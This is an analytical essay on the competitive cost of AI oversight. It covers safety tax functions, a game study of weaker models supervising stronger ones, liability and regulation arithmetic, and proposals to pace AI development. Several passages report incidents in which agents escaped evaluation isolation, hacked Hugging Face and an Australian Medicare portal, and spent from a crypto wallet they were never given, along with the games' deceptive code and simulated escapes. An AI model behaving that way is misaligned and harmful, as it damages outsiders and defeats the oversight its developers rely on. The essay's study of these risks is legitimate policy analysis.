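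Greater general ability helped the supervisor more in some games and its opponent more in others. In the debates and the simulated escapes, more capable models were better supervisors (Guards) but hardly better opponents (Houdinis). In the coding game, Houdinis gained more than Guards did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote faulty code that still ran, although they were no better at hiding the fault.

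An unaided human supervisor doesn't improve with each new generation of AI. If these patterns held for people, their chances of successful oversight would fall steadily in the coding game and in Mafia, where better models are also better at deception, but would stay about the same in the other two games. Supervision is therefore most likely to remain practical where people can design the task so that being smarter doesn't help the system evade them.

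Developers could also supervise in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next supervisor. Suppose a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini ten times out of eleven, and both ratings rise point for point with general ability. A single step to a system 800 points more capable succeeds 9 percent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time, and all four succeed 33 percent of the time. If the Guard has no advantage over an equally capable Houdini, the single step succeeds 1 percent of the time, and adding steps lowers the chance of success.

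Each stage takes time because developers have to build and test the intermediate system. A large capability gap between the supervisor and the supervised system can therefore cause delay, which is the most damaging penalty in a close race. Even a 33 percent success rate would be terrible if the supervised system could do lasting harm.

The games are much simpler than real supervision, and the models misbehaved because Engels and colleagues told them to, so the exact percentages are not forecasts. The results still show that a cheaper AI checker can't simply replace a human one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that such methods might not scale to superhuman systems, and that nobody has verified that the AI overseers are aligned.

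### Safety tax functions

The alignment tax may also rise for a while and then fall. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes such a path with a safety tax function, which is the ratio $S(C)/C$ at each level of capability. Here $C$ is the total investment in a technology's capability, and $S(C)$ is the total investment in safety that is enough to avert its dangers at that level.

For some problems the ratio falls once someone finds a solution. Error-correcting codes, for example, let engineers send messages reliably over a noisy line by adding a little extra data. Computer security is different, because new software keeps introducing weaknesses. With many technologies, people solve a large problem but a smaller burden remains permanently.

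Cotton-Barratt expects most such curves to have a peak. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions. In between, developers also have to do the research to find out what those precautions are. He lists four features that determine how hard it is to keep investing enough in safety, roughly from most to least important: the height of the peak, how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts, and the level where the tax finally settles.

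The height of the safety tax, meaning safety spending as a percentage of capability spending, determines how much capability a careful developer gives up. On a fixed budget, a 10 percent tax leaves the developer with 91 percent as much to spend on capability as a rival that spends nothing on safety, and a 100 percent tax leaves it with half as much. If safety required a thousand times as much spending as capability, the developer would have about a tenth of a percent as much.

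How suddenly the tax rises matters because it is a ratio of total safety spending to total capability spending, including past spending. Suppose a developer has spent $10 billion on capability and $1 billion on safety, and the required tax then rises from 10 to 50 percent. If the rise is gradual and the developer spends another $90 billion on capability as it happens, it needs $49 billion more for safety, or 54 cents for each new dollar of capability. If the rise comes after only $2 billion more, it needs $5 billion more for safety, or $2.50 per new dollar. A rival that ignores the tax could put all $7 billion into capability.

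The required spending also depends on how much risk people will accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk and thinks the curves for AI may lie far apart because people have little idea how hard the problem is.

### Where the peak might be

Unlike most technologies, AI can change its own safety tax. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that the tax rises if AI automates capability research before safety research, and falls if it automates safety research first. AI might also help governments and companies coordinate, which would make a high tax easier to bear. He expects the tax needed to prevent an existential catastrophe to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning.

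Before that, he argues, AI systems would struggle to cause such a catastrophe. A system about as capable as a person would find it hard to gain enough power to compete with existing organizations, or to get the computing resources for a secret laboratory. It could try to steer the laboratory that built it, but the staff would be watching for that and could shut it down.

He expects the tax to have fallen by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, because somewhat weaker systems will have worked out much of the theory of alignment and developers will have had a lot of practice. It should also be possible in principle to build a mind that mostly does safe and useful thinking and needs little supervision. If high taxes are still necessary, people will understand the danger better and find it easier to agree to accept them.

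Cotton-Barratt suggests, without much confidence, that the middle period is dangerous partly because AI may automate some fields completely while barely helping with others. He thinks capability research has an advantage because its results are easier to score, whereas safety research may need philosophical judgment about which directions are safe.

In the replies to the essay, Will Aldred questioned whether strongly superintelligent systems will have that judgment. He gave a 30 to 40 percent chance that they would be philosophically competent by default, even if they were trying to do what people wanted. He based this mostly on Wei Dai's writings. He noted that OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, did far better in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus, than in free-form writing. Philosophy has few clear right answers, so AI might stay relatively bad at it.

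Cotton-Barratt answered that he was relying on a weaker ability, that of reasoning well about complicated questions that have factual answers, even if nobody can test them directly. One such question is whether a new AI system would do something its users would regard as terrible. Developers can train this ability on smaller problems where they know the answers, and it is useful enough that he expects it to appear before strong superintelligence. He did not assume that AI would become good at questions like the foundations of ethics.

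Aldred found the distinction helpful but doubted that most alignment researchers count even the weaker ability as part of their problem. He thought things could go badly very quickly if they neglect it. His objection mainly casts doubt on the claim that the tax falls after the middle period. If AI remains poor at this kind of judgment, the tax could stay high or keep rising as systems become more powerful.

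Some evidence from 2026 fits the idea that research is easier to automate when its results are easy to score. Opus 5.5 beat the experts at choosing experiments with measurable results. Proposals for safety research are harder to score, so Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark by asking experienced safety researchers which of two proposals they preferred. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agree, but it estimates that another researcher would match only 77 percent of the benchmark's 92 answers, compared with 50 percent from guessing. Developers who want to automate this kind of judgment therefore have less reliable answers to test against, though proposals for capability research might divide researchers just as much.

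Even a correct estimate of this peak would answer only part of the question. Cotton-Barratt assumes that early systems are fairly safe because they couldn't overpower the organizations that use them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose influence because those organizations no longer need them. That loss could begin before AI is superintelligent and continue after the alignment tax has fallen.

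### The trend each argument needs

When careful firms lose market share because they grow more slowly, the outcome depends heavily on how the growth gap $g$ changes over time, since its accumulated total determines how far they fall behind. A constant gap of 0.01 a year takes 460 years to reduce them from half the market to 1 percent, but one that starts at 0.01 and doubles every three years takes about 20. If the gap starts at 0.5 and halves every two years, their share never falls below 19 percent. A small penalty today is therefore reassuring only if it doesn't grow quickly, and a large one may be survivable if it is temporary.

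Critch's production web scenario requires a high penalty while automated companies are expanding fastest. Suppose the economy grows 100-fold during this expansion, and human checks reduce a firm's growth rate by the same proportion as they reduce output in the bottleneck example. If AI works at a hundred times human speed, a firm whose staff check every task would keep only about 2 percent of its original share of the economy, while one whose staff check 1 percent of tasks would keep 80 percent. The argument therefore works only if firms cannot identify the decisions that matter, or if there are too many of those decisions to check.

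A safety delay of constant length can set a laboratory back further as AI progress speeds up. The Rundown AI reports an estimate by METR, the evaluation group, that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a three-month delay gives up as much progress as a delay of nearly six months used to. It doesn't necessarily let more rivals overtake, because a laboratory with a four-month lead can still wait three months. But one sudden, high peak in the penalty can decide a race, and a lower penalty afterward would come too late. A race to the bottom driven by developers' fear of losing doesn't require the real penalty to grow.

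Davidson's more persuasive version of gradual disempowerment requires a substantial, lasting alignment tax. If Cotton-Barratt is right about strong superintelligence, that tax should eventually fall, and the danger would come mostly from influence that careful owners lose before then. In Lo and Zhao's model, by contrast, selection can turn against people even if the alignment tax stays the same, because AI systems that learn to repair themselves gain less from serving people.

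Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires human work to become unnecessary in most of the economy, and a low penalty on oversight wouldn't prevent that. In the bottleneck example, checking 1 percent of tasks for 5 minutes each takes 0.05 percent of the labor people once supplied per task. Even if output grows 100-fold, people would do only 5 percent as much work as before. Careful firms could still compete, but most of their workers would have lost their jobs and whatever influence came with them.

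## What unsupervised systems lose, and how rules change the sum

The competitiveness penalty is a difference between two firms, so it shrinks when the careful firm's costs fall and also when its rival's costs rise. Suppose a firm saves an amount $G$ a year by dropping oversight, counting the wages, the delays and the opportunities it can now take. In exchange, it accepts an extra chance $\lambda$ each year of a serious accident. An accident would cost the firm $D$ in damage and lost work and $K$ in lost customers. It would also do $H$ of harm to outsiders, who recover a fraction $\ell$ of that in court. If the law requires oversight, regulators catch the firm with probability $\pi$ and fine it $F$. Dropping oversight pays only if

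$$G > \lambda\,(D + K + \ell H) + \pi F.$$

The freight broker example shows how much the terms on the right can matter. The weekly penalty of $16,000 left out the losses of truckers whom the unaligned system misled. If they lose $30,000 a week and recover 40 percent of it from the unscrupulous broker, that broker's earnings fall from $100,000 to $88,000, compared with the careful broker's $84,000. The penalty drops from 16 percent to about 4.5 percent, and an expected fine of $5,000 a week would make the careful broker more profitable. As with the rewards in Lo and Zhao's model, compensation and fines have this effect only if courts and regulators can tell which firm misbehaved.

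### Reliability and the production web

Before he wrote the production web story, Critch had argued that it is roughly correct to treat reliability as the only factor in decisions to deploy real-world technology. In terms of the condition above, this means $D$ and $K$ are so large that almost no firm would deploy an AI system it couldn't trust. That argument was one of his reasons for thinking that research on aligning a single AI system with a single user was less valuable than others believed.

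Christiano objected that the production web story contradicts this. In the story, companies adopt less robustly aligned systems because those systems can do more, and this harms even the people who deploy them, since shareholders eventually stop receiving any profits. If reliability mattered more than capability, the companies wouldn't have adopted those systems.

Critch replied that firms only require reliability to meet a threshold. He expected that threshold to be whatever lets each system's owners keep or increase their competitive advantage, which is much lower than what a world economy would need to keep people alive. Neither man persuaded the other about how alignment affects the timing of deployment, and they left the question open partly because companies keep so much of the relevant information confidential.

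The break-even condition supports Critch's reply about the threshold, though it doesn't show that the threshold is low enough for his story. If a firm saves $1 million a year by dropping oversight and would lose $20 million in an accident, it will accept an extra risk of up to 5 percent a year. If the accident would also do $180 million of harm to outsiders who recover nothing, a firm that counted their losses would accept only 0.5 percent. Competition for customers can therefore make AI fairly reliable and still leave it ten times as dangerous as it should be. But Christiano's point about the shareholders still holds, because their lost profits belong in $D$. Shareholders would leave those losses out of the decision only if they failed to foresee them or couldn't act together.

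### What OpenAI's agents cost, and whom

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented test of these terms. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not run its usual monitoring on that evaluation. The monitoring it has since adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

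OpenAI itself mostly lost time. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security and alignment work. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company described "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

A rough calculation suggests that skipping the monitoring was a bad choice even for OpenAI. If monitoring would add 5 percent to the computing used for evaluations, and evaluations use a tenth of all research computing, skipping it saves 0.5 percent of research computing. A halt that wastes one month of research loses about 8 percent of a year's work, so skipping the monitoring is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such a halt is below about 6 percent. But OpenAI chose to halt. A laboratory that closed the security hole and carried on would have lost less, so part of the loss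 comes from being careful after an accident, and a reckless rival would avoid that part.

As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI has not paid for the losses that others bore. Hugging Face asked it for $100 million worth of computing and a full record of what the agents did, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July (Constantin (2026), *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The $100 million is an opening demand, not a measurement of the harm. In September, a public interest law group sued over the breach, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked the court to order OpenAI to prevent a repeat, and the company says the case has no merit (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

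Most of the other victims were too small to bargain. Agents edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki almost 30 times to leave each other links (Fortune, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia on donations, found that OpenAI's agents had tried to misuse its tools and had possibly contributed to disruptions of its sites (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). In one outage that the traffic may have worsened, half of outside queries to its database of facts timed out (Novaknown, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*, 2026). A teacher is unlikely to sue over 30 edits, so $\ell$ is close to zero for harms like these, even when OpenAI is clearly at fault.

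### The Medicare portal

The agents' victims included the Australian government. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12 and reported it on September 10 by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency that runs Medicare didn't notice the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

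The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor. Australian officials did most of the immediate work. They had to confirm the weakness, secure the portal, and staff a taskforce and a review. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, Albanese didn't answer directly.

The breach may cost AI companies much more in the future. On November 10, the government announced a regulator that can impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, block independent checks or are slow to report incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a government review suggested a new crime, "failure to prevent", for a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. In the break-even condition, the penalties would raise $F$,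 and the checks and reporting duties would raise $\pi$. Both would rise for every company, including those whose agents stayed out of the portal.

Australia's response also gives one measurement of $R$, the time people need to notice a problem and change the rules. The government announced its plans two months after it learned of the breach and intends to legislate in 2027. If a law took effect two years after the breach, rivals would need a growth gap of about 2.3 a year to cut careful firms' market share from half to 1 percent before then. Few markets have ever had a gap that large. But a hacked government website is easy to recognize as a problem, and a law in one country would not change the rules in others.

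### Who finds out

Fines and lawsuits depend on somebody discovering what happened, and so far the company itself has often been the one to discover it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by October 16. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, on June 26, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and OpenAI didn't find out until September.

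Heavier liability could discourage companies from looking for incidents involving their own agents, unless the law also punishes nondisclosure. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching the records of billions of agent runs. A company that searches less finds less, so it has less to disclose and a lower risk of lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe.

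The size of the fine matters too. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If a company that drops its oversight has an even chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most 1.5 percent of revenue. That would deter a company that saves 1 percent of revenue by dropping oversight, but not one that saves 5 percent.

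### California's permit for driverless cars

Regulators can act much sooner where a company needs their permission to operate. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Six days after the construction incident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

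The construction incident caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It put road workers and other drivers at risk, but Waymo bore the loss. The company then also paused freeway rides in other states, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second freeway halt of the year, and the California restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems.

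Waymo hasn't published the cost, but its staffing figures show how large it would have to be to justify more supervision. At an assumed $30 an hour, its remote assistants cost about $350,000 a week. If each lost ride costs the company $10 in earnings, doubling that staff would break even if it saved 35,000 rides a week, or about 9 percent of the 400,000 a week it provided in February. Extra assistants might not have helped, because Waymo's software can reject their advice, and better software may be the cheaper remedy. Either way, the permit gives Waymo a commercial reason to pay for a remedy before anyone gets hurt.

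The restriction also penalizes only Waymo, whose cars misbehaved, because its competitors can still use the freeways. OpenAI didn't need a permit to run the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, and outsiders could respond only after the damage, with demands, lawsuits and proposals for new laws.

### What costly rules have done to other industries

Since the 1970s, American counties with dirty air have had to regulate polluting plants more strictly than other counties, which lets researchers compare similar plants under different rules. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, estimated that the stricter rules reduced the productivity of polluting plants by 4.8 percent, after correcting for price changes and plant closures. Given the spread in productivity that Syverson found within narrow industries,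 a loss of that size would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

Some business did move away from strict regulation. Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) found that strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to other counties. This overstates the national loss, because some of those jobs went to the less regulated counties, and a company that moves to the next county keeps its customers, suppliers and much of its staff.

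Environmental rules in one country can shift some business to others. Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. For the average industry, those costs explained a change in net imports equal to about a tenth of the total growth in trade. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's literature review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), found that countries regulating first suffer real but small short-run losses of trade, jobs and productivity, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. Transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers matter more than environmental rules to where companies locate.

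This evidence counts against the idea that any extra cost drives careful producers out of business, but it is less reassuring about AI. The penalties are only a few percent, so we can infer little from them about the effect of a 30 percent penalty. And much of what keeps a factory from relocating, such as the cost of shipping cement, doesn't apply to software that customers reach over the internet.

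But AI has other ties to particular places. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. Governments can also set rules for selling in their market, wherever a company is located. A drug company that moves its laboratory abroad still needs American approval to sell its drugs in the United States. Australia likewise plans to apply its standards to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, according to Associated Press' *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026).

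How much a country can demand this way depends on the size of its market. If a rule would cut a company's worldwide earnings by 5 percent and the country provides 2 percent of them, the company does better to leave. If a bloc that provides 20 percent imposed the same rule, the company would stay. The small country could still succeed if the company can sell a separate, compliant version there, since it would then lose only 5 percent of what it earns in that country. This works for rules about how companies use a model, but not for rules about how they train it.

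### Proposals to slow down together

A rule that binds every competitor can remove the penalty altogether, because none of them gains an advantage over the others. People in the AI industry asked for such rules in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

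Amodei made more specific proposals in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants frontier laboratories to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host independent evaluators, and the government to have the power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

If each generation of models takes six months, a 75-day wait stretches that to about eight and a half. A laboratory that waited alone would complete 12 generations in the time an unrestrained rival completed 17, and would soon lose any lead it had. If a common rule makes every laboratory wait, their order stays the same and each has 75 more days per generation to find problems, though customers get each improvement later.

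Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means established companies shaping rules to keep competitors out. The danger is real whenever compliance has a fixed cost. If evaluators and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent. The rule would create a large competitive penalty for small companies, including careful ones.

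The support of leading companies doesn't settle whether Sacks is right. A company that wants to be careful but would fall behind if it did so alone would ask for a common rule, and so would a company that wants to keep out newcomers. The details of Amodei's plan are more informative. It covers frontier laboratories, which would spare most small firms, and the wait would let exempt companies catch up with Anthropic. A company that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to propose either, or to offer the government a veto over its own training runs. It might still gain if the rules later spread to smaller competitors, or if its own staff ended up writing the tests.

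### Competition between states

National rules don't limit competition between countries, and in one version of Critch's story that competition gradually weakens the rules. Carlsmith shares part of this worry. He is comparatively optimistic about rules within one country, and thinks it natural for a state to regulate AI at least as strictly as flight or nuclear power. But one country's restraint has limited effect if another country shows none, and there is no world government to enforce a common rule.

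Carlsmith doubts, however, that two powers would always race each other. He gives an example in which a country that builds superintelligent AI first, in a rush, runs a 50 percent risk of human extinction. If its rival gets there first, the risk is 60 percent. If neither rushes, it is 10 percent. Let a world led by the country itself be worth 1 to it, extinction 0, and a world led by its rival $u$. Suppose also that if both go slowly, the result is worth something halfway between the two leaders' worlds. When the rival goes slowly, the country prefers to do the same if

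$$0.9 \times \frac{1+u}{2} > 0.5,$$

which means that $u$ has to be above $1/9$. When the rival rushes, holding back is worth at most 0.4, so the country rushes too.

If both countries value each other's leadership at more than a ninth of their own, each wants to match whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both could go slowly without a treaty to force them, as long as each trusts the other to do the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the condition holds for any enmity below about 0.89, so even quite hostile countries could meet it.

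The result depends on both governments believing in the danger. A government that puts the risk of rushing at 5 percent will rush unless $u$ is above 0.9, even if it thinks going slowly carries no risk. Carlsmith admits that such a government might reject an agreement outright. He also warns that arrangements strong enough to restrain every country could concentrate power dangerously, so removing the competitive penalty this way might bring about some of the dangers described in the selection argument.

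### Where accidents and laws don't help

Lawsuits can't take more from a company than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could prevent a disaster that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would do $1 trillion of harm. Preventing it is worth $1 billion a year to the world, but only $10 million a year to the company's owners, who can lose no more than the $10 billion. If the precaution costs $20 million a year, they will skip it.

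Competition won't correct the mistake either, because 99 percent of companies that skip the precaution will go a decade without the disaster. Their rivals will see them saving $20 million a year and suffering no harm. If the disaster caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

Rules about precautions work better here than liability for harm, because inspectors can catch a missing precaution even in a year when nothing goes wrong. If they catch one violator in five each year, a fine of more than $50 million makes the $20 million precaution worthwhile. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act also gives nuclear operators a reason to care about each other's safety, because every reactor operator must contribute to a common fund after a serious accident at any plant. The same law limits their total liability, so the public would bear most of the cost of the worst accidents.

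Some competitors are beyond the reach of these rules. A criminal who runs an open-weight model has no permit to lose, and no court can fine a foreign army for removing people from its decisions. For them, the condition reduces to $G > \lambda D$, where the only losses are their own. Whether they could displace careful competitors depends on their size, as Shulman argued about small countries.

These remedies also do not apply to the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but for a different reason. A company that replaces its staff with well-behaved AI causes no accident, breaks no safety rule and may please its customers. If people lose their influence because thousands of companies do the same, no single company has done enough harm for anyone to sue it, and $\lambda$, $\ell$ and $F$ are all zero. Only a rule aimed at the loss of influence, such as one that gives citizens a share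 of the profits or reserves certain decisions for people, would change the sum.
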